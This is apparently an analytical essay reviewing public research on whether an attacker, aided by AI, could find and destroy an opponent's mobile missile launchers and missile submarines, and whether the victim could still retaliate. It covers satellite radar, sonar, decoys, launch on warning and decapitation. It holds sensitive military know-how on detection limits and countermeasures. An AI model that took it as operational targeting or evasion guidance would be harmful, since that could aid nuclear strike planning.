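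Li had reached a similar conclusion by studying how well a planned American system of 21 satellites could detect a DF-31 launcher relocating in peacetime. Each satellite would have a given place in view for about 13 minutes. On a street with three-storey buildings close to the kerb, the radar could detect the launcher only from more than 51 degrees above the horizon, and moving-target radar does not work from almost directly overhead, so Li put the chance of detection at about one in four. The chance was similar on a road between hills and almost zero on a road lined with trees. A launcher driving steadily parallel to the satellite's path would also disappear from the radar for 36 to 100 seconds as it crossed the beam at right angles, and nearly every turn would hide it briefly for the same reason. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar might not be able to distinguish the launcher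 from the other vehicles leaving it.

The defender can also make the launcher harder to detect by radar. Li calculated that a simple box with flat, slightly tilted sides could in theory cut the launcher's radar echo a thousandfold from most directions. The United States would then need 2,139 satellites instead of 21. A fiftyfold reduction would still raise the number to 200.

The most detailed simulations are in *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT. MacDonald designed radar satellite constellations and used repeated random trials to estimate how often each would detect launchers. A second model estimated how the seeker's uncertainty about the launchers' positions grew, and a third simulated covering the resulting areas with warheads, in attacks on both a peer and a weaker opponent. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, and more in some conditions, at a cost of a few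 hundred billion dollars. MacDonald judged such a system unlikely to threaten mobile missiles because the countermeasures were cheap or already available.

Far more radar satellites are now in orbit than when Li wrote. The Finnish company ICEYE alone had launched more than 50 by the end of 2025. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had launched more than 200 small satellites, but has disclosed little about what they can detect. The United States is also developing satellites with moving-target radar to replace aircraft it has retired.

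These numbers shouldn't be compared directly with MacDonald's threshold of 50, though. At MacDonald's prices, each satellite would cost billions of dollars, whereas an ICEYE satellite costs $5–10 million. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that small radars of this kind can search only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as those the Congressional Budget Office considered. A hundred of them would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so each square kilometre searched would cost at best about half as much as with the large design. The main advantage of many small satellites is that they leave shorter gaps in coverage and look from more angles, which weakens Li's argument about buildings and hills. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. Known commercial constellations are much smaller than that, and it is hard to say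 how large the secret ones are.

### Nets, tunnels and disguise

Even with persistent surveillance, an attacker would still have to identify the launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a small intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that an attacker could not have used satellite images, however sharp, to pick it out from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. Such a disguise may be better than a decoy, because the defender doesn't have to build anything extra.

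Li cites reports that Chinese crews already use camouflage netting that distorts a vehicle's heat signature. Tunnels offer better cover. Jefferson Public Radio (2018) reported on satellite images of Sakkanmol, a remote North Korean mountain base with an underground missile facility. No satellite can see a launcher inside a tunnel, but the launcher has few ways out, and an attacker that knows of the tunnel can aim at the entrances. Lieber and Press similarly argue that China's dispersal sites protect launchers only if the attacker hasn't identified the sites or seen the missiles travel to them.

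The defender might also attack the satellites. Fetter and Sankaran say Russian and Chinese analysts have described plans to do this to stop the United States from tracking mobile targets. Burdette (2025) notes that American warnings about vulnerable satellites are often vague and lack technical support. Shooting down a constellation of hundreds would take a long time, and its owner could launch replacements dozens at a time. Jamming the satellites' radars over a few key areas looks more practical. Neither would help much against a surprise attack, because the satellites would have found the launchers before the defender knew it needed to blind them.

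### What AI adds

AI can sort images from thousands of satellites far faster than human analysts can. It can also shrink the area an attacker has to cover. A loaded DF-31 launcher weighs about 56 tonnes by Li's estimate and is 18 metres long, so it cannot use some roads and bridges. Software that combined maps with past sightings and the crews' habits might rule out much of the circle around the last known position. If it ruled out nine-tenths, the attacker would need about eight warheads after half an hour instead of 76. Crews could keep the software from learning their habits by choosing their sites at random.

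*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken 2020) makes the fullest case that such methods will work. Bracken, a professor emeritus of management and political science at Yale, expects the gain to come from combining many sources rather than from a breakthrough in any one sensor. Sources such as drones, satellites, hacked computers, security cameras, mobile phones and human informants would provide repeated observations of the same target, while AI decides where to look next and combines the results. During the Cold War, satellites passed only occasionally and agents seldom reported, so a launcher could go unobserved for long periods.

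Bracken (2026) goes further in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* and says that AI, together with these other technologies, now makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets. The main illustration is the phone app that American car insurers use to monitor their customers. By combining satellite positioning, mobile network data and other phone data, an insurer can tell how fast someone accelerates from a red light, how their driving changes after an hour or two at a pub, and whether a teenager has borrowed the car.

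The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the insurer's customers install the app themselves in return for a discount, while a missile crew has good reason to leave its phones behind. Soldiers can still be careless. In January 2023 a Ukrainian strike killed dozens of Russian troops in Makiivka, and Russia's defence ministry blamed their use of mobile phones. A few careless crews would be enough for damage limitation, but a disarming strike would need nearly every crew to reveal its location at about the same time.

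Fetter and Sankaran's discussion of false alarms bears directly on Bracken's latest article, though they wrote before it appeared. Launchers are so rare among vehicles that a program that mistook other vehicles for launchers just 0.01 per cent of the time could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. They also describe an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to recognise a missile from one angle. Tested from another angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. That test dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems, but it still shows the risk of relying on a program's own estimate of its accuracy.

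The many sensors Bracken describes could solve the false-alarm problem. If a second sensor had the same 0.01 per cent error rate but was fooled by different things, the two together would produce only one false target per hundred launchers. But a good decoy can fool several sensors at once, because it can look like a launcher to a camera, return the same radar echo and transmit the same signals. Fetter and Sankaran add that small changes to an image can make recognition software misclassify it, and that a trick that fools one program often fools others. A defender could therefore develop disguises without access to the attacker's software.

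Neither side can tell from peacetime exercises whether mobile launchers could be found in a war. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. The attacker's software would therefore have no examples of a full dispersal to learn from, and the defender may be saving its best decoys for a war. An attacker might well become able to find most of a rival's launchers on most days, especially if the rival is small, but the open evidence does not support the claim that it could find all of Russia's or China's at once.

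### The hunts in Iraq and Iran

Air forces have hunted mobile launchers in earnest several times, but never launchers of intercontinental missiles. In 1991 Iraq fired about 90 Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. Coalition aircrews reported destroying around 80 launchers, and special forces claimed more. The US Air Force's official survey of the war could not confirm any of these kills. Patrolling aircraft saw evidence of a launch 42 times, but located the launcher precisely enough to release weapons only eight times. Many of the claimed kills were probably decoys or ordinary lorries. Iraq did fire fewer missiles as the campaign went on, perhaps because its crews had to spend more time hiding.

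Lieber and Press point out in a Belfer Center brief that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 suggests that these improvements matter. Israeli aircraft and drones flew over western Iran almost unopposed, and the Israeli military said it had destroyed about 200 launchers, roughly half of Iran's total. Iranian salvos fell from well over a hundred missiles on the first night to a few dozen a day. Iran still fired more than 500 missiles in 12 days, and one of the last killed four people in Beersheba shortly before the ceasefire.

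The United States and Israel hunted Iranian launchers again in the war that began in February 2026. Outsiders can't easily check claims from such campaigns. A strike that collapses a tunnel entrance may trap the launchers inside without damaging them, so a launcher counted as destroyed may return to service once a crew digs it out. The Israeli figure for 2025 is much more believable than the claims of 1991, because launches fell so sharply, but it is still the attacker's own count.

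Intercontinental mobile launchers would in some ways be harder to hunt than Iran's were. Israel had 12 days and control of the air, and Iranian crews kept revealing their positions by firing. Drones could not circle over central Russia or China in the same way before a war, and a nuclear attacker could not wait for launches to reveal the launchers' positions. Destroying half of Iran's launchers was a major success for Israel, but destroying half of China's would leave 66, each with a missile that could reach the United States.

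Other differences favour the attacker. Intercontinental launchers are bigger and fewer than Scud launchers, and usually travel with guards and support vehicles. A nuclear warhead can destroy one from more than two kilometres away, whereas a conventional bomb has to land almost on top of it. Some launches also take a long time to prepare. The National Interest's *North Korea's New ICBMs* reports that American officials told a reporter they had watched North Korea's first intercontinental missile, which burned liquid fuel, for about 70 minutes before its test in July 2017. In a Chinese exercise that Li describes, the crew fired 27 minutes after starting preparations. An attacker using a submarine missile with a 14-minute flight would then have only 13 minutes to detect the preparations, decide to strike and launch.

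## Can missile submarines be found?

Satellites can photograph a missile truck in the open, but not a submarine at patrol depth. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar waves within centimetres. Light gets further, but even in the clearest ocean water, blue light loses about 2 per cent of its strength per metre. Sound travels much further than either, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound.

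### Sound and noise

The speed of sound in the sea falls with depth as the water gets colder, then rises again as the pressure increases. Sound bends towards the layer where it travels slowest, which is called the deep sound channel, and some of it travels hundreds of kilometres within that layer with little loss. Shallow seas have no such channel, so sound bounces between the surface and the seabed, and how far it carries depends on the temperature, the sediment and the direction.

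Stefanick (2025) argues in detail in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines will stay hidden. Much of the argument rests on how widely underwater sound conditions vary. Off China's submarine base on Hainan, a small change in direction can make the arriving sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. Background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Such differences can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work to make submarines quieter have.

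Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the searcher's position. Chinese naval researchers estimated how well American passive sensors would work near the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. A large seabed array would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres, but a slow one, such as a missile submarine on patrol, at anything from 5 to 63 kilometres. An array towed by a ship would detect the slow one at only 1 to 6 kilometres. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as a sign of how hard they are to detect even at close range.

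Active sonar sends out pulses and listens for echoes, so it works against a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulses from much further away than the searcher can hear the echoes. Warmer seas may make the search harder still. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound travels in the North Atlantic and western Pacific and found that warming shortens detection ranges in most areas.

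### Detections and false alarms

Sonar software has to classify each reading as a submarine or noise. Suppose five submarines are patrolling 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Russia's or China's patrol areas. Sensors divide the area into 30,000 squares and take one reading of each every hour. The noise follows a bell curve, and a submarine raises the reading in its square by three standard deviations, or by two if it is quieter.

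| Alarm threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms per hour | Submarines detected, out of five | Quieter submarines detected, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 680 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

At the lowest threshold, the searcher detects four of the five submarines but has to check 680 false alarms an hour. At the highest, the searcher has only one false alarm an hour but misses four of the five. If better processing doubled the louder submarines' signal relative to the noise, the searcher would detect 4.9 of them on average at the highest threshold, still with one false alarm an hour. Quieter submarines can undo such gains just as quickly, as the last column shows.

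Software can also link successive alarms into tracks, since a real submarine moves steadily, unlike random noise. But it will sometimes link unrelated false alarms into a plausible track. Stefanick notes that once false alarms become dense enough, tracking fails even with unlimited computing power. The density at which this happens depends on the sensors, so this doesn't rule out tracking submarines with a better network.

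A detected submarine may also be the wrong one. According to Finabel (2026), a European centre for army cooperation, passive sonar can't reliably tell missile submarines from non-nuclear ones, and active sonar is generally worse at it.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The United States did find Soviet missile submarines for much of the Cold War, as Long and Green describe in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within reach of American targets. SOSUS, a network of American hydrophones on the seabed, used the deep sound channel to detect the boats from hundreds of miles away. The locations it gave were rough, but good enough to direct aircraft and attack submarines to the area. An attack submarine could then follow a Soviet boat, sometimes for its whole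 patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing.

Outside experts had thought this impossible. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, called it inconceivable that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. Long and Green use such judgements to argue that public analysis has repeatedly underestimated secret intelligence work. Today's public forecasts deserve similar caution, because the performance of the best sensors is still secret.

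The evidence for the 1980s is thinner. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the middle of the decade, later said of Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is one commander's recollection, and most of the records that could confirm or refute it remain classified. Long and Green conclude that many in the Navy felt able to target a substantial part of the Soviet missile submarine force, but they take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked.

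Tracking Soviet submarines became harder in the 1970s, when the Delta class carried missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet home waters, which were too shallow for the deep sound channel. The Americans responded by towing long hydrophone arrays behind ships, developing sensors they could lay at short notice, and reportedly tapping Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. They could also wait outside a port and follow a submarine as it left.

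Newer submarines are much quieter. In 2021 an American general described Russia's latest attack submarines as nearly on a par with America's, and US naval intelligence had rated the Borei-class missile submarines as only slightly noisier than those. China's are louder, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to be found with high certainty once a crisis began. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is. Stefanick argues that a hunter without a clear advantage in quietness and speed can't do this reliably for weeks. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with. It had 50 in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

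### Home waters and the open ocean

American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, mostly without escorts, and rely on staying hidden. Russia and China keep theirs in defended home waters called bastions. Russia uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China probably uses the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and other waters near its coast.

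Stefanick works through a search of one such bastion, with assumptions that favour the hunter. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines, each in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the Americans know the boundaries. The hunters move at 10 kilometres an hour and detect everything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms. Each sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, so two of them cover one area in about 63 days. But a moving submarine can slip into water they have already searched. The chance of having found it after t days is therefore

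probability of detection = 1 − e^(−t/63)

After 60 days the hunters have a 62 per cent chance of having found any particular submarine, but only about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five. After 180 days the chance of having found all five rises to 77 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five within one day, they would need almost 2,900 attack submarines. Doubling the range of their sonar would only halve that number. In the American patrol areas, which are about ten times larger, the same search would take ten times as long.

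A real bastion also has defenders. They can lay mines and seabed sensors, fly patrol aircraft, and use active sonar freely because they don't need to hide. A missile submarine can lead a pursuer past friendly sensors, a practice known as delousing. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. The longer a hunter searches, the more likely it is to run into one of these defences. If the defender's sensors detect intruders at three times the rate at which an intruder detects missile submarines, the defender makes the first detection three times out of four.

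Stefanick concludes that American missile submarines at sea are essentially invulnerable and will probably stay so for 20 years or more. He finds that the vulnerability of Russian and Chinese submarines depends largely on whether the United States sends attack submarines to trail them early in a crisis, when it would also need attack submarines to protect carriers and defend Taiwan.

Most of this analysis concerns a long crisis or a conventional war, and is less reassuring about a surprise attack in peacetime. China often has only one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker might need to trail only that one successfully from port. The Chinese navy could harass an American submarine waiting outside Hainan, but would be unlikely to sink it in peacetime. Sending more missile submarines to sea would help China more than any new sensor would.

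### The proposed breakthroughs

The phrase "transparent oceans" comes partly from China's ocean research programme. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) treats the programme as part of China's effort to counter American submarines, but stresses that public information is limited and the conclusions are tentative. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer network for tracking vessels continuously across several seas.

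*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar improved detection, and Sanchez calls those advances "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. The Belfer Center's summary applies this conclusion to fleets that are survivable now, which leaves open whether China's is one of them.

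**AI and passive sonar.** Neural networks can classify underwater sounds better than older methods when they have enough training data. According to Stefanick, they work best when combined with models of ocean physics, and they still get worse as the signal weakens. Nobody has published a thorough test of how well they handle changes in location and season. The defender also has an advantage in collecting training data, because it can record the same waters all year and knows where its own vessels were at the time. An attacker would have to train its software on whatever it could collect secretly.

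**Satellite radar.** Radar might detect a submarine's wake where it disturbs the surface, though it can't reach the submarine itself. American and Soviet scientists studied this from the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, radar could pick out a wake in the right conditions, but the chance of detection fell dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. The method looks more useful against attack submarines moving quickly through shallow water, which again helps the defender of a bastion.

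**Satellite lasers.** A blue-green laser can detect a submarine directly, however slowly it moves. But clouds block the beam, and they cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second, each of about a joule, to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. That takes a laser of about 2 kilowatts, and the beam covers only a narrow strip. Even with strips 100 metres apart, one beam would need about 50 days of continuous firing to cover a bastion, and a satellite spends less than 1 per cent of its time over any one bastion. Covering a bastion once a day would therefore take several thousand single-beam satellites.

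**Quantum magnetic sensors.** A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. 19FortyFive, a defence website, reports that Chinese researchers have tested a quantum sensor, carried by a drone, that measures such distortions. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025) points out that the US Navy's newest helicopter detector already uses quantum effects, and its maker claims a range of 1.2 kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive has only about 2.2 times the range.

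Coy puts the upper limit on detection range in the near future at around 10 kilometres, if software could remove all the background noise. In one study of an airborne sensor, the noise left after processing was about 100 times the weakest field such sensors can measure. By Coy's formula, that much noise would cut the range to under 3 kilometres. Coy cites an estimate that detecting submarines throughout the world's oceans would take about a million floating sensors with a 10-kilometre range. One bastion would need about 10,000 of them, or 130,000 with the shorter range.

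**Underwater drones.** The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether submarines can evade uncrewed vessels indefinitely. Drones are cheaper and quicker to build than attack submarines, but they carry limited energy. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, so it could trail a submarine for less than two weeks.

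Stefanick therefore considers a relay, in which each drone trails the submarine for a while and then passes the task to another. If drones could signal one another over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. This estimate assumes signals so loud that the submarine could hear them. Small nuclear reactors would solve the energy problem, but each drone would then need the same quieting as a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much.

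### The case for a fast attacker

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale accepts many of these limits, agreeing that no country can now find all of another's submarines and that better sonar processing alone would leave the submarines with the advantage. But Pimpale argues that a state with a large lead in AI could combine sonar, satellites, magnetic sensors and drones, none of them decisive alone, and field the system in two to four years. Most of the remaining work is on software, such as signal processing and drone autonomy, which AI could speed up most. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design, so Pimpale expects the defender to be vulnerable in the meantime.

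A surprise attacker can also wait for a clear day, which in Pimpale's view makes clouds matter less, but the sky has to be clear over every submarine at once. If five patrol areas were each clear 40 per cent of the time, independently, all five would be clear together about 1 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran found much the same problem with photographing four American bases at once. Neither lasers nor radar can detect submarines under sea ice, where Russian boats often go.

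Detecting submarines by their neutrinos is the most speculative idea in the essay. A submarine's reactor emits perhaps 10^18 neutrinos every second, and no shielding can stop them, but almost all of them would also pass through a detector undetected. At the textbook reaction rate, a detector the size of Japan's Super-Kamiokande, which holds 50,000 tonnes of water, would register about one neutrino every six weeks from a submarine 100 kilometres away. Pimpale points to a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms, but that detector stood about 20 metres from a power station's reactor. Pimpale also suggests that an untested quantum effect might make detectors enormously smaller, but acknowledges that this may be physically impossible.

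The estimate of two to four years is a judgement and isn't based on a model of production or deployment. Pimpale considers manufacturing at scale the largest uncertainty, because much of the knowledge it requires isn't written down and is therefore hard to train an AI on. The essay argues more broadly that AI could make huge satellite constellations affordable, which would matter more to the outcome than any single sensor.

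### Which limits would bind a far more capable AI?

The sceptics assume a fairly ordinary pace of research. Stefanick forecasts 20 years ahead and Sanchez speaks of decades. Stefanick also expects sensor improvements in the United States, Russia and China "to proceed in parallel", so that each country can use a new technology to protect its own submarines before a distant rival can use it against them. That is sensible for normal competition, but it would not hold if one country had a large AI lead. If one side did 20 years of research in three, Stefanick's forecast would be little guide to the result, though the sceptics' physical arguments would still apply.

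| Method | What better AI could not remove | What it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Some sounds are too faint to separate from the noise | Combining readings from many sensors |
| Active sonar | The pulses warn the submarine | The number and cost of transmitters |
| Satellite radar | A slow, deep submarine may leave no distinct trace on the surface | Recognising fainter wakes |
| Satellite lasers | Clouds block the beam, and light fades exponentially with depth | The number and cost of satellites |
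| Magnetic sensors | The signal falls with the cube of distance | Removing noise |
| Underwater drones | Small hulls store little energy, and signals between drones can give them away | Autonomy and production cost |

Depth is the clearest example of a physical limit on detecting submarines. Pimpale says lasers can detect them down to 200 metres and that China is developing a system to reach 500. In the clearest water, light returning from 500 metres would be more than 100,000 times weaker than light from 200, and most bastions are much murkier. AI research cannot make seawater more transparent, although better lasers and detectors could recover part of the loss.

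But nearly all these limits are on range, and an attacker can make up for short range by using more sensors. No physical limit prevents a sensor from detecting a submarine a kilometre away. Stefanick calls 100,000 drones impractical mainly because of their cost and upkeep, obstacles that a state with far better AI and automated factories might overcome.

Such a state would still have to deploy the sensors without alarming its rival. It could disguise a few satellites as commercial, but not tens of thousands of drones in the Barents Sea. The defender could also respond without waiting for a new class of submarine, by sending more boats to sea, moving them under the ice, or flooding the area with decoys that play recordings of real submarines. Even if the attacker found most of the fleet, it could still miss a boat able to retaliate.

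## Could the victim still fire back?

A missile submarine that escapes an attack can retaliate only if its crew has authority to fire, and a missile in a silo can be used only if the launch order arrives before the enemy's warheads. An attacker that can't find all of the victim's weapons might therefore try to strike faster than the victim can decide, or to disable the nuclear command system that would carry the order.

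### The thirty minutes

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, worked out a timetable for the American response to an attack by Russian land-based missiles.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that missiles are heading for North America |
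| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and bring advisers onto the call |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | Ground radars confirm the attack by minute 15, and the president decides |
| 17–20 | The president confirms his or her identity with a code, and the Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check that the order is genuine and send the launch signals |
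| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to decide, and the last missiles leave their silos just as the first warheads could arrive. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, while an issue brief from NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, quotes a figure of at most twelve. Much of the difference probably comes from how long it would take to establish that the attack was real, which nobody can know in advance. Any other delay would also shorten the time to decide. Blair notes that senior advisers have sometimes failed to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real alerts.

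Missiles fired from closer range would leave much less time to respond. Li estimates that a submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in 14 minutes, when the president in Blair's timetable would still be deliberating. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection before reaching their targets.

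The United States would struggle to launch an entire disarming strike from close by, though. About 970 of its roughly 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles are on submarines. On an ordinary day, 8 to 10 of the 12 operational submarines are at sea, and together they could fire about 650 to 810 warheads. Aiming two at each Chinese silo would take 686, leaving few or none for mobile launchers, bases and command posts. At Blair's rate of one missile every 15 seconds, a submarine with 20 missiles would also need about five minutes to fire them all.

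Land-based missiles would make up the shortfall, but Chinese satellites could detect them almost half an hour before they arrived. The missiles would also cross Russia, whose leaders would have only minutes to judge whether Russia was the target.

### Firing before the warheads land

A state that can't protect its silo missiles can launch them on warning of an attack, so that the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. The United States has been able to do this since the 1970s, when satellites that detect launches began to supplement radars that gave only about 15 minutes' warning.

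Officials disagreed about whether launch on warning was wise, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, thought it would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. In 1979 William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, wanted to remove the option from the war plan. He argued that the sensors were not good enough to show that the silos were under attack, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway. President Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would use the option.

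Launch on warning may deter attacks mainly through that uncertainty. If an attacker saw even a one-in-ten chance that 400 missiles would leave their silos in time, it could not count on disarming the United States, however accurate its warheads.

Russia can also fire before an attack lands. Kristensen and colleagues note that both countries keep early-warning systems and large numbers of silo missiles for this purpose. According to the National Security Archive, President Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia would do so.

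China is the uncertain case. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably made progress in 2024 towards being able to launch on warning, which it calls an "early warning counterstrike". Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China probably had five such satellites by early 2025, and large ground radars can check their reports. In December 2024 its forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a launch on warning would require.

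An alert four minutes after launch leaves 26 minutes before missiles with a 30-minute flight time arrive, but only ten if they come from submarines and take 14 minutes. In Blair's timetable, the first missile launches four and a half minutes after the president's order and the last after nine and a half. If Chinese crews were equally fast, their leaders would have five or six minutes after the alert of a submarine attack to order a launch in time to get the first missiles out, but only about half a minute to get them all out.

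It is also unclear whether China intends to fire on warning. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that Chinese interest in the idea is growing, while the policy of never using nuclear weapons first has not changed. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China could use the same satellites and silos to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without launching on warning. They also describe a November 2021 exercise in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation, but Chinese reports did not say whether the unit had a nuclear role.

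China's equipment may also be unreliable. In early 2024, American intelligence officials reported that some of China's new silos had lids that would prevent an effective launch, though the Pentagon thinks China has probably repaired them. China can probably now detect a missile attack in time to respond, but the open evidence does not show that it could launch all its silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads landed.

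### False alarms

A state that launches on warning risks starting a nuclear war because of a faulty sensor. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines and reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a computer error, reasoning that a real American attack would involve far more missiles. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), he did not report the warning up the chain of command, where it might have led to an order to retaliate.

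Surprise attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it gives one convincing false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Then about 100 alarms in every 101 will be false. If a second kind of sensor must confirm each alarm, and the fault that caused a false alarm would also trigger that sensor only 1 per cent of the time, a confirmed alarm is about as likely to be real as false.

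The United States requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, usually satellites and radars. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China probably has no such firm rule. Richter and Tom found Chinese military researchers more interested in using AI to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment. That could reduce errors overall, but officers might not be able to tell whether two sensors had detected the missiles or only one. Richter and Tom rely on technical papers and public statements, which are weak evidence of the secret procedures, and they acknowledge that they can't be highly confident.

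*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, advised the United States to keep the ability to launch quickly. It also noted that leaders feel less pressure to fire if they expect enough weapons to survive. A proposal described by the Council on Foreign Relations relies on this. The president would "decide under attack" but order the military not to fire until a set time, which would allow a false alarm to be discovered first. The proposal suits the United States better than China, which keeps few missile submarines at sea.

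### Killing the leaders

An attacker could also try decapitation, an attack meant to kill the leaders who can order retaliation or cut them off from their forces. Nuclear states have spent decades preparing for this. Blair expects that if an attack destroyed the Pentagon's war room, Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska would take over sending launch orders. An airborne command post or a backup one near Camp David could also send them. The order is about half the length of a tweet, so any surviving communications link could carry it.

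Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described how nuclear command systems are protected from attack in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Better AI would not help an attacker much against these bunkers, because the attacker may already know where they are. AI might make airborne command posts easier to find, but the curvature of the Earth limits how far away a radar can track them.

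Leaders can also give others authority to fire in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this for various circumstances. In Britain, each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the missile submarines. If a commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. No prime minister has revealed what their letter said, so an attacker can't know whether killing the government would prevent retaliation.

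The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Winter-Levy described Perimeter as automatic, but according to Schwartz and Horowitz, a person still had to take the last step.

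These arrangements make decapitation dangerous for the attacker, because silence from the capital is one of the conditions for retaliation. Decapitation would also remove the people with whom the attacker could negotiate a surrender. But a British commander might take hours or days to work out what had happened, and the attacker could use that time to hunt for the submarine. Winter-Levy similarly thinks an attack on communications might help the attacker most by gaining time to find submarines and mobile launchers.

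China may be more vulnerable to decapitation than Russia or Britain. By its own description, its nuclear command is highly centralised, and missile bases need a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the top military body. China has not disclosed any arrangement like Perimeter or the British letters. It may have a secret one, though, and an attacker that wrongly assumed it had none could lose its cities.

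### AI and cyber attack

AI could change the threat to nuclear command most quickly through cyber attack. By September 2026, governments were adopting AI systems that could plan, adapt and act with little human control (Isabelle Williams, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, NTI, 2026). That month, the AI company Anthropic published evidence that states and other groups were trying to use advanced AI in cyber operations.

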